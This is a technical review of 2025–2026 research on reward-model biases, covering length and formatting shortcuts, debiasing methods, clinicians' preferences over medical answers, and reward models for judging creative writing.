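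Training minimises a modified version of the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma(\Delta r_i - \lambda_1 K_i) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

Here Δr is the preferred answer's lead in score, and ρ is the correlation between the scores and one of the listed features, calculated over a batch of answers. The first change makes training push the scores apart more strongly when the two answers are similar in length, tone and so on, since the listed shortcuts can't explain those verdicts. The effect is small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. When Δr and K are both 1, the push is only about 7 per cent stronger than in ordinary training. The second change penalises any correlation between the scores and a listed feature.

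On RM-Bench answers, the scores from a Llama model trained this way were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy, while those from an ordinary reward model built on the same Llama model correlated strongly with length. The kernel method's model had benchmark results of 90.6 on Easy, 76.3 on Normal and 46.9 on Hard. Its average was slightly higher than any other model's in the comparison, but the difference between Easy and Hard was still 43.7 points, about as large as for Skywork's 2024 model.

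A model whose scores don't correlate with length can still do this badly when the wrong answer is more elaborate. One possible reason is that the correlation mixes answers to different prompts. If mathematics answers tend to be long and to receive low scores, while the longer of two answers to the same prompt tends to receive the higher score, the two tendencies can cancel out in the overall correlation. Only the second tendency affects the choice between two answers to one prompt. Another possible reason is formatting, which RM-Bench varies but Ye and colleagues do not describe measuring. They acknowledge that the method's performance depends on identifying the relevant shortcuts.

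Surprisingly, the method's list of shortcut features also includes GPT-4o's ratings of how helpful the answers are. Penalising a reward model when its scores agree with these ratings could make it less likely to learn one of the main reasons people prefer one answer to another.

### Removing directions from a finished model

A remedy from March 2026 works on reward models after training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, begin with pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a concise and a verbose correct solution to the same mathematics problem. They record the hidden representation h of each text, average the representations of the verbose solutions, and subtract the average for the concise ones. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction p that roughly represents verbosity inside the model. For any new answer, they subtract the part of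 h that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In a scalar reward model with r = ⟨u, h⟩, the edit lowers the score by (p · h)(u · p). The first factor measures how strongly the model represents the answer as verbose, and the second measures how much the final layer rewards that representation. If the final layer penalises verbosity, the second factor is negative and the edit adds back the points a verbose answer had lost.

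Length bias can favour either long or short answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on correct solutions of about 171 words, longer versions of the same solutions averaging 477 words, and incorrect solutions of about 184 words. An older model favoured verbose correct solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was verbose. Removing the direction reduced both kinds of error.

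The researchers used the same technique on expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent, and removing the corresponding direction made the drop smaller. Removing either direction did little harm to average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, which was 70.1 per cent before any intervention, 69.3 after removing the length direction, and 70.1 after removing the one for doubt. Removing the length direction also did little to improve the models' choices among 64 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, raising average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

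This method did not remove some biases. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that reward models had otherwise answered correctly, the models preferred agreement with the user in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The models' scores were also weakly correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing. Fein and colleagues do not expect removing a single direction to eliminate this bias either. Authorship played a similar role in Verhoeven and colleagues' data.

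A test of stated confidence shows how hard it can be to separate a bias from useful information. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence when the answer was correct. In one Skywork model, the confidence directions held mostly bias, and removing them raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the directions held some useful information too, and removing them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing half of each component left it unchanged.

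### Why clearing known shortcuts is not enough

Even if a remedy completely stopped a reward model from responding to length, tone, flattery and formatting, the model could still be predicting the experts' verdicts from other shortcuts rather than from their reasons. Ruling that out would require a complete list of shortcuts, and nobody knows when such a list is complete.

Preventing a reward model from using one shortcut can make it rely more on another, as adding a third feature to the earlier medical example shows. Suppose every preferred answer in the training data is sound, long and divided by headings, while every rejected answer is unsound, short and without headings. The contributions of the three features must add up to 2. If the pretrained model represents length three times as strongly as soundness, and headings twice as strongly as soundness, training from zero gives contributions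 of about 0.14 for soundness, 1.29 for length and 0.57 for headings. If the researchers then prevent the model from using length and train it again, the contributions become 0.4 for soundness and 1.6 for headings.

The model now relies more on soundness but is worse at some comparisons. When a sound answer without headings is compared with an unsound answer of the same length with headings, the probability that the model prefers the sound answer falls from 0.39 to 0.23. Testing its accuracy on comparisons like those in training would not reveal the change. Removing length from the finished model instead would leave the contributions of soundness and headings unchanged, but a policy trained on the corrected scores could still raise its score by adding headings. Fein and colleagues warn of the same danger in real models, where correcting one bias may redirect it rather than remove it, because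 the misleading features are correlated with one another and with quality.

The other weak point is that a listed feature may be a good reason to prefer an answer to some prompts. A patient who asks how to take warfarin safely may need a list of interactions and warning signs, which makes the answer longer. Formatting can help a reader find the dose. A cardiologist who prefers such answers may be responding to the features that a remedy suppresses. Fein and colleagues accept this for length. They want a model that doesn't let length outweigh correctness, but it need not be indifferent to length in general.

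DynaCF has this problem with each edit. Its rules are meant to preserve an answer's content, and for ordinary text the check requires a token overlap of at least 55 per cent. An edited answer could lose the sentence about bleeding and still pass. The reward model's score ought to fall after that edit, but DynaCF would count the fall as sensitivity to a shortcut and give the pair less weight. Liu, Miao and colleagues concede that their edits may sometimes remove useful information.

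None of the three studies showed edited answers to the people whose verdicts had trained the reward models. Suppose cardiologists still prefer the warfarin answer after an editor removes its headings, but change their minds when the editor removes the warning about bleeding. A reward model that learned the reason behind their preference should give the answer about the same score without the headings and a much lower score without the warning. A model that passes only the first part of this test has learned to ignore headings, which it could do without learning anything about warfarin.

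## Clinicians' comparisons of medical answers

Methods for removing shortcuts assume that experts have better reasons for preferring an answer than its headings or length. But if headings also sway cardiologists, a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with headings has learned the cardiologists' preferences correctly. Two studies from 2026 measured how closely clinicians' choices follow the way answers are presented, and a third gave a reward model written clinical criteria so that it did not have to infer them from verdicts.

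For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians judged pairs of medical answers that ordinary users had already compared, with three physicians labelling each pair. They agreed with the users on only 60 to 64 per cent of pairs, and with one another more often. Expert comparisons therefore contain information that lay comparisons lack, but these rates don't show whether that information concerns medicine or a shared professional taste in presentation.

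### Preference and safety ratings in MOOVE

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate language models' answers to medical questions. At least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries had made 26,804 comparisons of answers by 13 models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They picked the better of two answers and rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The paper measures safety by the ratings for harmlessness and accuracy, counting −1 or −2 as a failure.

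The most preferred models were not reliably the safest. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest preference score but failed on harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of ratings, compared with 7.2 per cent for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last in preference among the 12 models listed but failed in 6.8 per cent. However, the models did not all answer the same questions, and some had to interpret images of heart traces, which proved especially hard. Elhassan and colleagues accept that the failure rates are not a fair comparison between models.

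Better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how the ratings of the chosen and rejected answers compared, as a percentage of votes.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equally | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy | 61.0 | 36.9 | 2.1 |
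| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5 | 39.1 | 2.4 |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46 per cent of votes the chosen answer was rated no better than the other on harmlessness, but nearly all of those votes were ties. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they considered less harmful 93 per cent of the time, and the one they considered more accurate 97 per cent of the time. A clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe has to choose on other grounds, and could reasonably prefer the clearer explanation. These figures fit the paper's title less well than the model rankings do.

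But the close match between votes and ratings may be partly an artefact, because a clinician who already likes an answer may rate it generously on everything. The ratings are also opinions, and clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness.

### Dividing preference into safety and surface

To find out what predicts the votes, Elhassan and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to three groups of features. The "safety signal" consists of the differences in accuracy and harmlessness ratings. The "surface signal" consists of the difference in length and the differences in clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. The third group records whether an answer refused to help or told the user to seek care. They measured each regression's fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares its log-likelihood ℓ with that of a model that gives every answer a probability of 0.5:

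$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{model}}}{\ell_{0}}$$

The last column of the table converts these values into the geometric mean probability that each regression assigned to the clinicians' choices.

| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety signal | 0.551 | 0.73 |
| Surface signal | 0.588 | 0.75 |
| Refusing or referring | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| All features | 0.731 | 0.83 |

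Elhassan and colleagues then divided each group's pseudo-R² by the total for both groups. Over 5,146 comparisons, the safety signal's share was 48.3 per cent and the surface signal's was 51.7 per cent. From this they conclude that surface features outweigh safety.

These percentages overlap because the safety ratings and surface features largely predict the same votes. Their pseudo-R² values add up to 1.139, although a perfect fit would be 1. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves the fit by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves it by 0.143. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the fit with both groups included, could come from either group. Like soundness and length in the earlier example, safety and surface usually favour the same answer, so the votes can't show which of them clinicians were following.

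How the researchers sorted the features matters even more. In the warfarin example, the incomplete answer is dangerous because it omits the risk of bleeding. A clinician who prefers the complete answer has a good medical reason, yet the analysis counts completeness as a surface feature. Clarity can also have clinical value if it prevents a patient from misreading a dose. Only length is plainly a matter of presentation, and the published division doesn't separate it from completeness and clarity. The shares differ by 3.4 percentage points, so moving completeness to the safety group could easily reverse the result.

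The surface share was above half in all six specialty categories that Elhassan and colleagues list. It ranged from 54.1 per cent in internal medicine to 66.4 per cent in urology, with paediatrics at 54.8 and surgery at 57.8. Since all six exceed the overall figure of 51.7, the other roughly 3,100 comparisons presumably depended more on safety. Elhassan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that medical expertise does not stop fluent writing from swaying judges, but showing that would require a comparison with lay judges, which the analysis did not include.

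Clinicians also tended to choose longer answers. According to the paper, 50 per cent of long answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 23 per cent of short ones. If so, a policy that learned to write at length could do serious harm. But even the rate for short answers is higher than the overall failure rate of every model the paper lists, so the two sets of figures must have been calculated differently.

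### Formatting and stated reasons in MedArena

Clinicians on MOOVE rated clarity and completeness themselves. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, instead counted formatting marks in the text. Their platform lets clinicians ask their own questions and choose between answers from two randomly selected models. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences covering 12 models.

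Wu and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to separate formatting from the quality of the model that wrote the answer:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k d_k\Big)$$

Here θ is the rating of the model behind each answer, d is the difference between the answers on one style feature, in standard deviations, and γ is that feature's coefficient. The last column below shows how often an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature would beat an otherwise equal answer.

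| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headings | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Only the coefficients for bold text and lists are statistically significant. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length added little to the prediction once the other terms were included. Wu and colleagues conclude that length contributes little to how clinicians perceive quality. However, the interval for the length coefficient includes effects large enough for the longer answer to win 58 per cent of the time. If a model always writes long answers and clinicians like them partly for their length, the model's rating θ can also include some of that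 effect, which the length coefficient would then miss.

The models' ratings with and without controls for style were highly correlated (0.96). In the table of ten models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1139 to 1093 with the controls and lost first place to GPT-4o, which fell from 1119 to 1110. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but remained ninth. The high correlation suggests that style has little overall effect on a leaderboard, which averages over many answers by each model. Style can matter more for a reward model, which is often used to compare answers from a single policy. The θ terms then cancel, and differences in style can determine which of several answers with similar content scores highest.

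Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of their votes, and GPT-4o-mini sorted them into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and a tenth references and guidelines. The proportions varied by task, and for questions about communicating with patients, 60 per cent of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity. The most common reason overall, depth and detail, is close to completeness, which Elhassan and colleagues classified as a surface feature.

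Some clinicians gave formatting as a reason for their choice. One preferred an answer with better formatting and "more information instead of just a list", which fits the negative coefficient for lists. But fewer than a tenth of votes came with a reason, and earlier studies of clinicians' reported and fitted weights had shown that clinicians can be wrong about what influenced their judgments.

Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on a pair of answers, which suggests that presentation could have influenced them. Two answers of typical length contain about 8,000 characters, or perhaps 1,300 words, several times more than most people can read in that time. An expert may need only the decisive passage, and bold text helps her find it. Bold text would then affect her verdict by directing her to a good reason, and the coefficient would not separate this effect from a preference for bold text.

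### What a perfect copy would learn

Suppose a reward model reproduces these clinicians' choices perfectly, and the coefficient for bold text reflects a real effect. When two answers are equally sound but one has a standard deviation more bold text, the clinicians choose that one 65 times in 100, and the reward model scores it 0.63 higher. Best-of-n sampling keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so from 16 equally sound answers it will always keep the one with the most bold text, even though the clinicians' preference for bold text is only moderate. An answer with a standard deviation more bold text can also win when its content is worse, if the worse content lowers its score by less than 0.63.

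Neither a held-out test nor a shifted test on new questions judged by the same clinicians would reveal any fault. It would be more informative to remove the formatting and show the edited answer to both the reward model and a clinician. If only the reward model changes its choice, it failed to learn her reason and relies on a shortcut. If she changes hers too, the model copied her, and the next step is to tell her what happened and ask whether she stands by her choice. If she doesn't, the model has learned a reason she rejects.

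More varied comparisons can correct a shortcut that the clinician doesn't share, but not a preference that appears throughout her verdicts, even if she disowns it. If she consistently favors answers with headings, suppressing the model's response to headings might make it a better grader. It would also lower the model's accuracy on her held-out verdicts, so a developer who relied on that measure would reject the change.

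Neither Elhassan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues asked clinicians to reconsider their choices in this way, so it remains unknown how often clinicians would disown a reason. The closest evidence is the small share of MOOVE votes for an answer that the voter rated lower on harmlessness or accuracy. Elhassan and colleagues reverse these votes when they calculate a safety-adjusted ranking of models. Developers could also reverse them in training data, but this would change at most about 6 per cent of the 5,168 votes and none of the ties, which are the votes that presentation is most likely to decide.

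### Giving the reward model clinical criteria

Another approach is to give the reward model explicit criteria. For *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of criteria for each of about 50,000 medical questions. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the lists, physicians reviewed batches of 500, and the corrected lists served as examples for the next round of drafting. In one case, a user had asked the model to answer as a doctor about an aunt's liver cancer, and the draft list penalised any answer with a disclaimer that it came from an AI. The physicians objected that the disclaimer is a safety requirement.

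Each list has three parts. Safety criteria describe serious errors, proficiency criteria describe what a good answer must contain, and excellence criteria describe extras such as empathy. The answer with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency breaks ties on safety, and excellence breaks any ties that remain.

GPT-4.1 then judged the answers on each criterion, agreeing with human experts 93.2 per cent of the time. A pair of answers with five applicable criteria becomes five training examples. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry one, except that the reward model receives the criterion along with the question. The preferred answer can differ between criteria. In the warfarin example, A would win on warning about bleeding, while B might win on brevity.

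For the test, licensed physicians judged answers to 795 new questions against criteria produced in the same way. This gave 5,505 comparisons on single criteria, 230 of them about safety. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The overall column shows how often a model picked the right answer under the three-part rule.

| Model | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical, 8 billion parameters | 90.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
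| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| PairRM, a general preference model | 79.4 | 81.7 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 49.7 | 52.2 | 65.6 | 64.3 |

The advantage over GPT-5 comes almost entirely from safety, where it amounts to 23 of the 230 pairs.

To compare this with preference-only training, Geng and colleagues removed the criteria and trained the same model to give each answer a single score. Pairwise accuracy fell from 88.5 to 83.2 per cent, and safety accuracy from 90.3 to 81.3. The verdicts for this version still came from the clinical criteria, so the drop can't be due to clinicians' taste in formatting. But some of it may be due to the test's design. If answers are compared on one criterion, a model that never sees the criterion has to guess which consideration counts. The size of the drop in safety accuracy is also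 uncertain, because the main results give the full model's figure as 87.4 per cent.

The benefit appears smaller on UltraMedical, a separate set of medical preferences. Geng and colleagues relabelled its training pairs with their criteria. Qwen3-8B reached 81.9 per cent accuracy when trained on verdicts alone, 82.3 with the whole list of criteria added, and 83.6 with a separate example for each criterion. The corresponding figures for a Llama model were 81.9, 82.5 and 83.1.

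The results for policies trained on the reward model's scores are hard to use. The abstract reports that the policy gained 22.3 points in accuracy and 21.7 in safety, but these figures match the reward model's improvement over the original Qwen3-8B. The policy's scores for proficiency, excellence and safety also match, to two decimal places, those of the full reward model in the experiment that removed the criteria. At least one of these sets of figures is probably a mistake.

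Explicit criteria aim to capture justifying reasons by listing what physicians, on reflection, think should count, rather than what moved a particular physician. The reward model no longer has to infer which consideration matters, but it still has to judge whether an answer meets the criterion, and it could use a shortcut. Long answers are more likely to contain any given warning, so a model could do fairly well by guessing from length. Replacing the warning with harmless text of the same length would test for this. The physicians who marked the test answers also worked from the lists, so the high accuracy shows agreement about how to apply the criteria, but not which answers the physicians would have preferred without the lists.

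Geng and colleagues trained their reward model on GPT-4.1's labels and tested it on physicians' labels. Replacing clinicians with a language model is particularly risky for judgments of safety. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted language model with 204 human raters from MOOVE. The model agreed with the panel less than the median rater did, and it distinguished less sharply between answers than clinicians did on harmlessness and fairness. It was a Qwen model, so GPT-4.1 may do better. But GPT-4.1's 93.2 per cent agreement with experts is for all criteria combined, and its agreement on safety could be lower.

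Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did not train on clinicians' preferences, leaving that to future work. Elhassan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues analysed clinicians' votes without training a reward model on them. None of these four studies trained a reward model on clinicians' own comparisons and tested what it had learned. Researchers could run a good test with the MOOVE data by training a reward model on the votes alone, then testing it on held-out pairs of similar length that clinicians rated equal on clarity and completeness but different on harmlessness. A model that had learned only to reward presentation would do little better than chance on those pairs.

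## Reward models for creative writing

Facts such as the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen limit how much a medical verdict can depend on taste, but no comparable facts settle which of two short stories is better. If anything justifies a verdict on fiction, it is qualities such as originality and pacing, which good readers weigh differently. Researchers therefore use people's preferences as the standard, and they have chosen very different groups: trained annotators, Reddit users and professional writers. Their findings also conflict on whether a model judges writing better when it gives an explanation before its verdict.

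### Pairs that correctness could not decide

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a set of comparisons in English and Chinese first released in October 2025. Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems to marketing emails, and a language model expanded the outlines into full prompts. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt. An automatic filter then removed about 15 per cent of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

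Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant creative and fit for publication, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic. The annotators came from a professional annotation service, passed a test in critiquing texts and had eight hours of training, so they had practice in judging writing but were not necessarily writers. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the pair passed a check for confounding factors such as a large difference in length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

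The researchers then tested seven existing reward models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the lowest and highest scores among eight genres in brackets.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 (21.7 to 59.6) | 53.5 (18.2 to 61.5) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 (44.8 to 78.3) | 55.6 (46.1 to 72.7) |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 (41.4 to 65.2) | 52.0 (38.5 to 63.6) |
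| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 (21.7 to 59.6) | 51.2 (40.4 to 81.8) |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 (37.9 to 64.8) | 50.3 (27.3 to 57.5) |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 (52.2 to 71.3) | 62.6 (45.7 to 90.0) |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 (65.5 to 92.0) | 73.3 (56.1 to 86.4) |

The scalar models averaged 52.7 per cent, and Ying and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect objective errors. The best generative model reached 81.8 per cent in English, so they also suggest that judging subjective quality may require reasoning before the verdict.

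The scalar models have real differences that their average doesn't show. A model that guessed on 1,200 pairs would almost always score between 47 and 53 per cent, so RM-Mistral's English score of 62.6 per cent is well above chance. AceMath, a grader built for mathematics, and the much larger Skywork-Gemma model have the same English score in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error.

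The wide spread across genres is partly noise. The Chinese poetry scores are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre contains only about 11 pairs. AceMath's 18.2 per cent would then mean two right out of 11, and random guessing would do that badly or worse about 3 per cent of the time. The differences are harder to dismiss as noise in fiction and humour, which cover many more categories than poetry. The best model scored 89.6 per cent on English fiction but 72.9 per cent on English humour.

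The matching also left length as a possible shortcut. The preferred English answers averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. Formatting could instead lower a model's score. The annotators' guidelines gave a subheading at the start of every paragraph as an example of formulaic writing, while many general reward models score elaborate formatting highly. Such a model could score near or below chance here even if it responded to some of the qualities that the annotators valued.

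### One generative model's result

Most of the evidence that written reasoning helps comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two generative models scored between 50 and 63 per cent, about the same range as the better scalar models. All three generative models also differ from the scalar models in their training data and starting models, so even if they had consistently scored higher, that would not show that the written reasoning was the cause.

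Another group's paper, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reports a much lower figure for the same model, with RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scoring 59.8 per cent on WritingPreferenceBench. The paper's own method, which writes a list of criteria and then judges the answers against it, came first in that comparison with only 63.2 per cent. The reason for the gap of about 20 points between the two RM-R1 figures is unknown, but differences in prompts or in the order in which the judge saw the two answers could have contributed. If the lower figure is right, the generative models have little advantage on this benchmark.

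Ying and colleagues also found evidence against a simple benefit from reasoning when they asked 14 general-purpose language models to state and justify their preferences. Average accuracy was 53.9 per cent, and models with built-in reasoning did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 per cent in English, compared with 68.7 for Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no built-in reasoning.

Small models that judge fiction can have cruder faults. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) follows two families of 7-billion-parameter models through the usual stages of training as assistants. Training made their judgments depend more on the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. When asked which text was "more creative", the trained models no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order, although they passed a competence check when asked which was better. Such a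 model's judgments of creativity may have little to do with how a story reads.

### LitBench and Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its verdicts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. In each pair of stories, the one with more votes counts as preferred. No expert judged the stories, and a voter may not have read both stories in a pair.

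Votes also depend on things other than the writing. A story posted early has more time to collect them, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later. They also required at least ten votes per story and a clear difference in votes. The longer story was still preferred in 65 per cent of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

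These precautions made a difference. A small scalar model trained without the rule about posting times reached only 65 per cent on the test, despite having many more pairs to learn from. Without the length correction, it reached 70 per cent and strongly preferred longer stories.

The best scalar model trained on the cleaned data agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of test pairs. A generative model that output only a letter did equally well. Another generative model, trained to write its reasoning first by imitating rationales from GPT-4.1, reached 72 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained for the task, reached 73 per cent. Fein, Russo and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds noise when a model judges narrative quality.

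They also tested the scalar model on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model scored them to select the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-scoring 41 per cent. Claude's choices did no better than chance. The result shows some transfer from Reddit votes to other readers and to machine-written stories, but the effect is modest given that the two stories came from opposite ends of the model's ranking. Because both the judges and the kind of story had changed, the drop from 78 per cent could reflect different tastes as well as shortcuts that worked only on Reddit.

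### Why the two studies disagree

The LitBench models were trained on tens of thousands of verdicts from the same forum as the test, and scored 78 per cent on held-out pairs. The reward models in WritingPreferenceBench scored 53 per cent, but they had not been trained on its annotators' judgements. The two results are therefore compatible. The lower score shows that general reward models had not already learned these annotators' preferences, but it doesn't rule out that a scalar model could learn them from enough of the annotators' comparisons.

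The source of the verdicts also seems to matter. Two models that judged both benchmarks without training on either agreed more often with Reddit's votes than with the English annotators. The figures were 71 and 49 per cent of pairs for DeepSeek-R1, and 70 and 57 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini. The annotators may have looked for qualities that popular stories often lack. But the gap may have other causes, because Reddit users wrote the LitBench stories while language models wrote the answers in the other benchmark. Fein, Russo and colleagues also chose their prompts for the judges by accuracy on Reddit data, and some of the candidate prompts told the judge to predict votes rather than choose the better story.

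Reasoning may have reduced accuracy in LitBench because of how the model learned to reason. GPT-4.1 on its own agreed with the votes on only 70 per cent of test pairs, so a model that imitated its reasoning was copying a judge less accurate than the letter-only model. Experiments by Raychev and colleagues with LitBench stories support this explanation. An untrained model with 4 billion parameters was 60.0 per cent accurate when it reasoned before judging. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised accuracy to 64.7 per cent, while reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts and left the reasoning free, raised it to 83.2 per cent. These percentages aren't comparable with LitBench's because the verdicts in this test came from a larger reward model trained on the votes. Within the experiment, the training method affected accuracy far more than whether the model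 reasoned at all.

A broader benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), adds evidence for scalar models. In its tests, a leading scalar model was slightly more accurate on writing than on reasoning tasks (67.7 against 65.9 per cent), while a generative one was less accurate on writing (62.4 against 65.7 per cent). The paper suggests that the writing samples, which average about 1,450 tokens, may be long enough to distract generative models with surface variation. That explanation is untested, but the result is another reason not to assume that written reasoning generally helps reward models judge creative writing.

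### Better judges, worse teachers

An accurate judge is useful mainly if it can also train a better writer. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed comparisons, but letter-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, all except the one with the smallest policy. Across all eight settings, the best ratings of policies trained by letter-only judges averaged 126 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. However, the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero in three of the settings.

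The mismatch also appeared within a single training run. The researchers saved a reasoning judge at several stages and used each version to train a policy. The version that was 79.2 per cent accurate produced a better policy than the final version, which was 82.3 per cent accurate. In another run, a policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.

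The reference evaluator was itself a letter-only learned model, and the judges' training method changed along with the format. Raychev and colleagues also acknowledge that no human readers checked the evaluator's verdicts on the policies' stories, and that the evaluator came from the same Qwen family as the judges. When they had a different Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the letter-only policy's story in 42, close to an even split.

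The stories give another reason for doubt. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the letter-only policy at its highest-rated point began with the same line. An editor reading the whole batch would notice this at once, but a reader who saw only one of the stories might like it, and a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise repetition across hundreds of prompts.

### Learning from professional writers' edits

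In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on writers' edits instead of votes. The edits come from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models drafted and expert writers improved, with about eight edits per paragraph. Elsewhere the paper describes these writers as students on master's programmes in creative writing. The edited version of each paragraph counts as preferred, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10.

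An edited pair is more informative than a choice between two unrelated stories, because the subject and most of the wording stay the same and the remaining differences are the ones the writer thought worth making. But every rejected paragraph is purely machine-written and a human has edited every preferred one, so a model can predict the verdict by recognising machine prose, without learning the writer's reasons. This shortcut partly overlaps with those reasons, because clichés and needless explanation are signs of machine prose and also make it worse.

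The researchers trained models on 1,000 of the pairs and tested them on five datasets, four judged by experts and one by a crowd. They also tested Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text that was not trained to judge literary quality. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The encoder is a fairly small language model that processes text but does not generate it. The two Llama models have 70 billion parameters each and were trained only on pairs.

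| Test set | What the pairs contain | Encoder | Pangram detector | Llama, no rationales | Llama, rationales in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine writing | 99.8 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | Long stories, human and machine | 80.6 | 72.6 | 45.1 | 80.5 |
| LAMP | Held-out drafts and edits | 72.6 | 56.5 | 71.7 | 74.9 |
| Style Mimic | Human writing only | 67.3 | 47.3 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
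| LM Arena | Machine writing only, crowd verdicts | 51.0 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 70.2 |

The near-perfect results on Synthetic Mirror are weak evidence of literary judgement, since the detector achieved the same. GPT-4o could tell the two kinds of writing apart but consistently preferred the machine's, so it scored only 7.5 per cent. Without this dataset, the encoder's average falls to 67.9 per cent and the detector's to 56.2.

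Style Mimic is the most revealing test because people wrote both paragraphs in each pair, so a model cannot succeed by recognising machine prose. The encoder picked the paragraph experts preferred in 67.3 per cent of 300 pairs, well above chance, so it had learned something about quality beyond the difference between human and machine writing. The Llama models, trained on the same edits, picked the paragraph experts had rejected more often than not.

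The encoder performed at chance on LM Arena, where ordinary chatbot users supplied the verdicts. These users may have rewarded completeness or length where a professional would cut. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest noisy judgements as another cause. The dataset remains a common test for writing judges. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models on human critiques, uses it alongside LitBench.

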